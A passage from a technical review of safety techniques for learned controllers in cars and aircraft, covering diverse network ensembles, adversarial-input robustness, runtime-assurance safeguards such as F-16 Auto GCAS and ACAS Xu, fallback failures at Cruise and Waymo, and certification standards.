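Wen and colleagues then tested rejuvenation in the CARLA driving simulator, using three sizes of one object detector, YOLOv5, as the versions. The car drove each of eight routes ten times, five with the system reloading one detector every 3 s and five without reloading. Because each run lasted only about 30 s, the researchers made faults far more frequent than in the calculation. A detector became compromised after 8 s on average and stopped responding after another 16 s.

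The car collided in 33 of the 40 runs without periodic reloading and in none of the 40 with it. On one route, they also varied the interval:

| Time between reloads | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| 3 s | 0 of 5 |
| 5 s | 1 of 5 |
| 7 s | 2 of 5 |
| 9 s | 3 of 5 |

This is good evidence that reloading helps when damage is frequent and a clean copy repairs it. By the testing formula given earlier, 40 runs without a collision give 99% confidence that the collision rate is below about 11% per run. The tests don't show how much the three versions contributed, because no run used a single detector reloaded at the same interval.

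When no majority of the detectors agreed, the car kept its current speed and steering. This is dangerous if there is an obstacle ahead, and it conflicts with the reliability calculation for two networks, which counts a missing answer as safe.

### Inputs altered to fool a network

An attacker can target α with adversarial inputs. Two networks may rarely fail on the same image in ordinary driving, but an attacker can search for an image that makes both fail.

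A simple method is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker calculates how the network's error measure, L, changes with each pixel of an image x, then moves every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that makes the error larger:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL).

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculates the direction each time, and keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. It usually finds much more damaging images.

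Both methods need the gradient of a particular network, but the altered image often fools other networks too. Networks trained on the same labelled images rely on many of the same patterns, including faint textures that people don't notice. Disturbing one of these patterns misleads every network that uses it. An attacker without access to the car's networks can therefore train a substitute on similar images and use its gradient to alter images.

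Researchers have tried to reduce this weakness through training. In 2019, Tianyu Pang and colleagues trained the members of an ensemble to assign different probabilities to the wrong classes, and it resisted the attacks they tried better than an ordinary ensemble did. The following year, Florian Tramèr and colleagues designed stronger attacks that bypassed thirteen published defences, including this one. The defences had appeared more effective than they were largely because earlier tests used attacks that were too weak or poorly matched to the defence.

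### Weighted voting on traffic signs

*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) tests whether ordinary diversity helps if the voter accounts for how dangerous each network's mistakes are. It gives every possible confusion between German signs a severity score. Mistaking a 30 km/h limit for 80 km/h scores 10, a minor confusion scores 1 and a harmless one scores 0. A network's risk is its average score over all test images, and its weight in the vote is inversely proportional to that risk.

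They trained AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0 on the same images, used half of the test set to calculate the weights and tested on the other half, about 6,300 images. The table compares unaltered images with images altered by ten PGD steps at ε = 0.03:

| System | Correct, unaltered | Correct, PGD | Severe errors, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.3% | 46.9% | 539 |
| VGG16 | 97.3% | 56.8% | 195 |
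| EfficientNetB0 | 98.2% | 55.5% | 118 |
| Majority vote | 97.9% | 61.7% | 338 |
| Weighted vote | 98.2% | 60.7% | 62 |
| Weighted soft vote | 98.4% | 62.2% | 48 |

FGSM did little damage, and the weighted soft vote, which takes a weighted average of the networks' probabilities, still got 98.1% of signs right at ε = 0.05. Under PGD, it misread 38% of signs but made far fewer severe errors than the other systems. The majority vote made severe errors much more often, probably because it used AlexNet's answer whenever all three networks disagreed.

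The comparison between the weighted vote and single networks under attack is unreliable. EfficientNetB0 had a weight of 0.573, more than half of the total, so the weighted vote always gives the same answer as EfficientNetB0. Their results are identical on unaltered images, but under PGD the weighted vote scored 60.7% and EfficientNetB0 scored 55.5%, which suggests the two tests used different altered images.

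Gao and colleagues don't state which network they targeted with the altered images used to test the vote. AlexNet's results are the same in that test as when it was tested alone, so the target may have been AlexNet. If so, images aimed at AlexNet cut EfficientNetB0's accuracy from 98% to 61%, which would be a clear example of an attack on one network also working on another.

They also report no attack on the vote as a whole. A weighted soft vote is a weighted sum of three networks' outputs, so an attacker who knows the networks can calculate its gradient and treat it as one large network. The results cover only attacks aimed at other targets, so they don't show how well the vote resists an attacker who knows about it.

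### Several models or one larger one

Three networks of similar size need about three times the computation and memory of one. If they share a processor, they also take longer to produce a result, as in the image-classification test described earlier.

The extra computation often improves accuracy only slightly. Gao and colleagues raised accuracy on unaltered signs from 98.2% to 98.4% by adding AlexNet and VGG16 to EfficientNetB0. In their standard forms, VGG16 has about 138 million weights and EfficientNetB0 about 5 million. A larger EfficientNet might have achieved the same gain with less computation, but they didn't test one.

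The ImageNet results of Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues allow a rough comparison:

| System | Correct |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 alone | 76.5% |
| ResNet-50 and ALIGN, trained on different data | 83.4% |
| BiT-1k alone | 82.9% |
| CLIP-L alone | 85.1% |
| CLIP-L and a network that scored 77.6% alone | 85.7% |

Two modest networks with very different training together beat one strong network, BiT-1k, but lost to a stronger one, CLIP-L. Adding a second network to CLIP-L gained another 0.6 points. The systems differ in training data as well as size, so the table doesn't show which design is best for a fixed amount of computing.

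A single larger model's confidence score can warn of possible errors, as disagreement between two versions does, without needing a second network. To justify adding another version, developers would have to show that disagreement catches errors the larger model makes with high confidence, and that the car can respond safely whenever the versions disagree.

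## Use in aircraft and road vehicles, and what certification accepts

The US Air Force has flown an override system much like Simplex on its F-16 fighters since late 2014, though it guards a human pilot rather than a learned controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over when an aircraft is about to hit the ground and returns control once the danger has passed. Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016, when a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 ft to below 8,000 ft in under ten seconds. As his instructor called for the third time for him to recover, the system levelled the wings and pulled out of the dive less than 3,000 ft above the ground.

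### How the F-16 system decides

Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, and Skoog (2009), in *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, describe a decision with five steps:

1. The navigation system places the aircraft on a digital terrain map.
2. A computer scans the terrain ahead and keeps the highest point at each distance.
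3. It simulates the recovery, which consists of a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5 g pull and a climb.
4. It adds a margin for errors in the map, the navigation and the simulation, then compares the path with the terrain.
5. If the two meet, the autopilot flies the recovery.

This is the implicit kind of monitor described earlier, with a single fallback manoeuvre.

The designers used time rather than height to judge whether a switch to automatic recovery was unneeded. In flight tests in the 1990s, pilots dived towards terrain, pulled up when they reached their comfort threshold and rated their anxiety. The designers concluded that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it was aggressive and began no more than 1.5 s before the last possible moment. An F-16 at 400 knots loses about 155 m of height in 1.5 s in a 30° dive and about 270 m in a 60° dive, so no single height margin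 would suit both.

The 1.5 s is also the total error allowed from the map, the navigation and the recovery model. If their errors could add up to more than that, the system would have to either annoy pilots by switching too early or risk hitting the ground. The designers fixed the limit on early switches first and made the rest of the system accurate enough to meet it, whereas the car's margin in the earlier example balanced two kinds of crash.

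Their priorities, in order, were to do no harm, not to interfere with the mission, and to prevent collisions. The system doesn't act during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it needs has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, choose smaller margins for low flying or switch the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's view that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off. For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Lyons, Ho and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms did the most to earn their trust.

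According to Skoog, research aircraft had made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries by 2009. The team planned to start the next tests with at least 4 s of spare time and work down to 1.5 s. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s in service, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both counts are undated.

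According to Lyons and colleagues, the designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the crashes in the historical record. The rescues can't confirm that figure, because counting them leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. Even 12 successes in 12 independent emergencies would show, with 99% confidence, only that the system works at least 68% of the time.

When a supporting subsystem fails, Auto GCAS stands down and leaves a trained pilot in charge. This would not suit a learned controller, because the unverified neural network would be left flying without a safeguard. Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots who trust the system too much may fly more aggressively. The training experiments described earlier showed that a learned agent can similarly come to depend on its safeguard.

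### A neural network with a table behind it

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, has a learned version that engineers can check unusually well. Once a second, the standard system chooses one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It looks up the best one in tables that take up about 4 GB, a lot of memory for certified aircraft electronics. Researchers trained networks to reproduce the tables in about 150 MB, but such networks sometimes give a different advisory from the tables.

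*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* proposes keeping a network and storing the parts of the table that it gets wrong. The design has four steps, the first three of which take place before flight:

1. Engineers divide the possible encounters into small boxes, using the table's own grid points as corners.
2. For each box, verification software works out every advisory the network could give anywhere inside it.
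3. If the table also gives all of those advisories within that box, the network may act there. Otherwise, the engineers store the box and its table entries.
4. In flight, a simple check finds the current box and uses either the network or the stored table.

A fast but approximate verifier settled most of the boxes in about 15 minutes, and slower, more exact tools took two to three days on the rest. Judging from the memory figures, one of the new networks failed in about 170 of 304,000 boxes, compared with about 40,000 for the earlier networks. Storing the exceptions took about 4 kB.

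The 304,000 boxes cover only encounters in which the two aircraft fly at one fixed pair of speeds. Dividing the full horizontal problem would take about 37 billion boxes. The designers justify the shortcut by arguing that these speeds are the worst case "most of the time", which isn't enough for a proof. They also claim that the outputs will be exactly the same as the table's, but their test doesn't ensure this. In about 13% of boxes the table gives more than one advisory, and the test allows the network to give any of them at any point in the box.

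The method works because the table is a complete specification that aviation authorities already recognise. No equivalent table lists the right brake command for every camera image. The network and the safety net also receive the same measurements of the other aircraft, so a false position would affect both. The paper proposes a certification argument with 120 elements, but the system has not been approved.

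### Learned agents in a fighter

The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test new flight controls. Learned agents first flew it in late 2022. DARPA (2023), the US defence research agency that ran the programme, reported no major problems in the early flights but some differences from the simulations. In September 2023, an agent flew a mock dogfight against a human pilot in another F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 ft of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

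The agents flew with a safeguard from the 1990s. According to The Air Current, the aircraft monitors more than 200 limits. When it approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controls, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot on board. The engineers upgraded the computers to run learned agents but did not change the safety trips. The school's chief test pilot said this kept each test no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight.

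This arrangement closely resembles Simplex with a learned controller, except that the final fallback is a human. The flights therefore show that the safeguard lets engineers test a learned agent in a real fighter, but not that an automatic fallback could replace the safety pilot. Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to disengage the agent during the dogfights, but this doesn't show how often the automatic trips disengaged it.

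A gentler safeguard has flown on the same aircraft, but with a human at the controls. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a filter that mixes the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre:

u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup.

When the aircraft is far from any limit, λ is 0 and the pilot has full control. As the simulated backup manoeuvre comes closer to breaking a limit, λ rises towards 1. Unlike the command filters described earlier, this one doesn't need to calculate how each possible command would change the safety margin, so it is easier to use with a detailed aircraft model.

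The filter enforced limits on g-force, altitude and position in all 14 test scenarios over five flights, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to exceed those limits. If the scenarios were independent random trials, they would support a failure rate below about 28% with 99% confidence, so most of the case for the filter still rests on its mathematics and the aircraft model. An earlier study, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), put a related safeguard around a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

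More recent flights gave the agents live sensor data. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes tests in April 2026 in which an agent used an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft. A parallel programme tested safety rules that stop an agent from exceeding limits set by its operators. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports a total of 27 intercepts over eight flights. That count measures what the agent can do, but a safety assessment would also need data on how often the safeguards intervened.

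### Dissimilar computers in airliners

Airliners use diversity in conventional software and hardware, without learned components. The Airbus A320 controls its elevators, ailerons and spoilers with two types of computer. The two types come from different suppliers and use different processors. Each computer has a command channel and a monitoring channel with separately written software, so the aircraft carries four different programs for these functions. If all the computers fail, the pilots can still control the rudder and the trim of the horizontal tail mechanically.

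Boeing varied less of the software in the 777. Its engineer Y. C. Yeh described the design in 1996. The aircraft has three primary flight computers, each with three lanes. The lanes in each computer use different makes of processor and run code from different compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, but the source code is the same. This protects against a flaw in one processor or compiler, but a mistake in the source code can affect all nine lanes at once. The 777 also has a direct mode, in which simpler electronics pass the pilots' commands to the control surfaces without using the primary flight computers.

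Neither manufacturer diversified every part of its design. Airbus's separately written programs must all meet the same Airbus requirements for how the aircraft should fly, so an error in those requirements could affect every program. Both designs also keep a simpler way to fly the aircraft, so they don't depend on diversity alone.

### Separate perception channels in cars

Some developers of automated cars apply the same idea to perception. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, builds one model of the surroundings from cameras alone and another from radar and LiDAR. Many other developers merge the sensor data before detecting objects, which can make detection more accurate but leaves no separate results to compare.

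Three Mobileye researchers argued in 2017 that separate channels could greatly reduce the driving needed for testing. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua consider three channels with a majority vote. Suppose each makes a dangerous error with probability p in an hour, and any two make one together with probability at most cp². Independent channels have c = 1. The vote then fails with probability at most

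3cp².

With p = 10⁻⁵ and c close to 1, this is below 10⁻⁹. The developer would need to test each channel only to 10⁻⁵, which takes about 460,000 failure-free hours, instead of testing the whole system for 4.6 billion hours.

The algebra is correct, but everything depends on c. In terms of the error overlap α used earlier, c = α/p. If two channels share a fixed fraction of their errors, making both channels better therefore makes c larger. The table applies levels of dependence from the earlier experiments to channels with p = 10⁻⁵:

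| Dependence between channels | c | Share of errors in common | Upper bound on failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 0.001% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Students' programs, all shared failures | about 10 | 0.01% | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Students' programs, the pair from opposite coasts | about 1,000 | 1% | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Three traffic-sign networks | 37,000 | 37% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

In the last row, the bound is no better than the failure rate of one channel. These experiments used programs written from one specification and networks trained on the same images, so they probably overstate how often a camera and a radar fail together. A metal drain cover, for example, may cause an error in a radar but not in a camera. However, the common causes described earlier, such as heavy fog and gaps in shared labels, can affect more than one channel.

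Measuring c would take as much driving as the method was meant to save. For the vote to reach 10⁻⁹, any two channels can share no more than about one error in 30,000. Showing that with 99% confidence requires about 138,000 errors by one channel, none of them shared by the other. At one error every 100,000 hours, collecting that many errors would take about 14 billion hours. Deliberately testing in fog, glare and darkness would produce errors faster, but a developer would then need to know how often each condition occurs on the road.

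The possibly-perfect bound described earlier does not require measuring c, but it applies only if one channel is simple enough that it may have no faults. The LiDAR detector in Perception Simplex might qualify under its stated conditions, but in a system with two learned channels, neither would.

Separate channels are still useful during development, because engineers can study the recordings in which they disagree.

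### When the fallback does harm

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

According to Cruise's recall report to the US road-safety regulator, the software mistook the collision for a side impact. It was programmed to pull the car out of traffic after a side impact but to keep it in place after a frontal one. A review by the engineering firm Exponent found that the car had briefly detected the woman's legs but had not classified or tracked them. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and Cruise changed the software in 950 cars.

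Pulling over was the wrong fallback here, and a perception error triggered it. It is usually sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may be hit from behind. In Simplex terms, the car was outside the region in which pulling over was safe, but its state estimate placed it inside. Staying still would have required less information. A fallback that needs perception to select or carry out its action can't be verified separately from that perception.

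A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 put out traffic lights across much of the city, and many of Waymo's driverless cars stopped at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests came in faster than staff could answer them, leaving cars waiting in the road.

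Requesting human help is a reasonable fallback for a single car, but a fleet can overwhelm the workers who provide it if many cars need help at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs a minute of help every ten hours, at random times. On average, fewer than two workers would be busy. If a power cut makes 500 of the cars request help within ten minutes, answering them in that time takes 50 workers. A reliability figure for a single car doesn't reveal this problem because it is calculated as if help were always available. The cars' fallbacks fail together, and a fleet of identical cars is especially exposed to this because they respond to the same event in the same way.

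### What certification rules accept

Aviation has a standard for runtime assurance, ASTM F3269. Hobbs and colleagues associate it with an approach in which engineers focus most of their verification on the monitor, the switching logic and the fallback, so they can use a complex controller that existing standards can't certify. The standard also allows several fallbacks, such as one for avoiding the ground and another for avoiding other aircraft. Two may be needed at once, and Hobbs and colleagues call the best way to combine them an open research question.

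The general rules for aircraft and cars both let engineers split a demanding safety requirement between two parts, but they differ in how they treat the part with the less strict requirement. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, grades requirements from A (least strict) to D. Engineers can split a grade D requirement into B and B, C and A, or D and ordinary quality management. The last split suits Simplex, with the monitor and fallback at grade D and the learned controller under ordinary quality management.

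The aircraft guideline ARP4754A sets development levels from E (least strict) to A (strictest). If a failure would be catastrophic, engineers can develop two independent parts at level B, or one at A and the other at no lower than C. A learned component behind a level A safeguard would still need to reach at least level C. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* explains that this is difficult because existing development standards don't fit components whose behaviour comes from data.

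Both sets of rules require evidence that the two parts are independent. Under ISO 26262, running two copies of the same software isn't enough to lower the grade unless an analysis shows that no common fault can defeat both, or that such a fault would leave the vehicle in a safe state. The same concern would apply to two networks trained on the same data. Splitting a requirement changes only how carefully engineers must develop each part, and doesn't entitle them to multiply the parts' failure probabilities.

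Regulators and standards bodies are still working on rules for learned components. SAE and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, set up a joint group to produce a development process for these components, under the numbers ARP6983 and ED-324. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 that combines "learning assurance", meaning evidence about the data and training, with extra protection such as a monitor or backup where that evidence leaves too much risk. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed rules on trustworthy AI. In its 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes components that stop learning before use from those that keep learning in operation, and favours starting with low-risk uses. The roadmap is a plan of work, so following it does not certify a component.

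For cars, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, supplements ISO 26262 with requirements for AI components. It calls for a safety argument that covers areas including the training data and the component's performance after release. A developer who places a learned detector behind a verified safeguard still has to make that argument for the detector.

None of these documents gives a formula for the benefit of diverse versions. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, addresses the question most directly, accepting that separately developed versions may avoid some common errors but noting that the degree of protection usually can't be measured. It therefore treats diversity as additional protection for software that has already met its verification objectives, a condition that three unverified networks and a voter would not meet.
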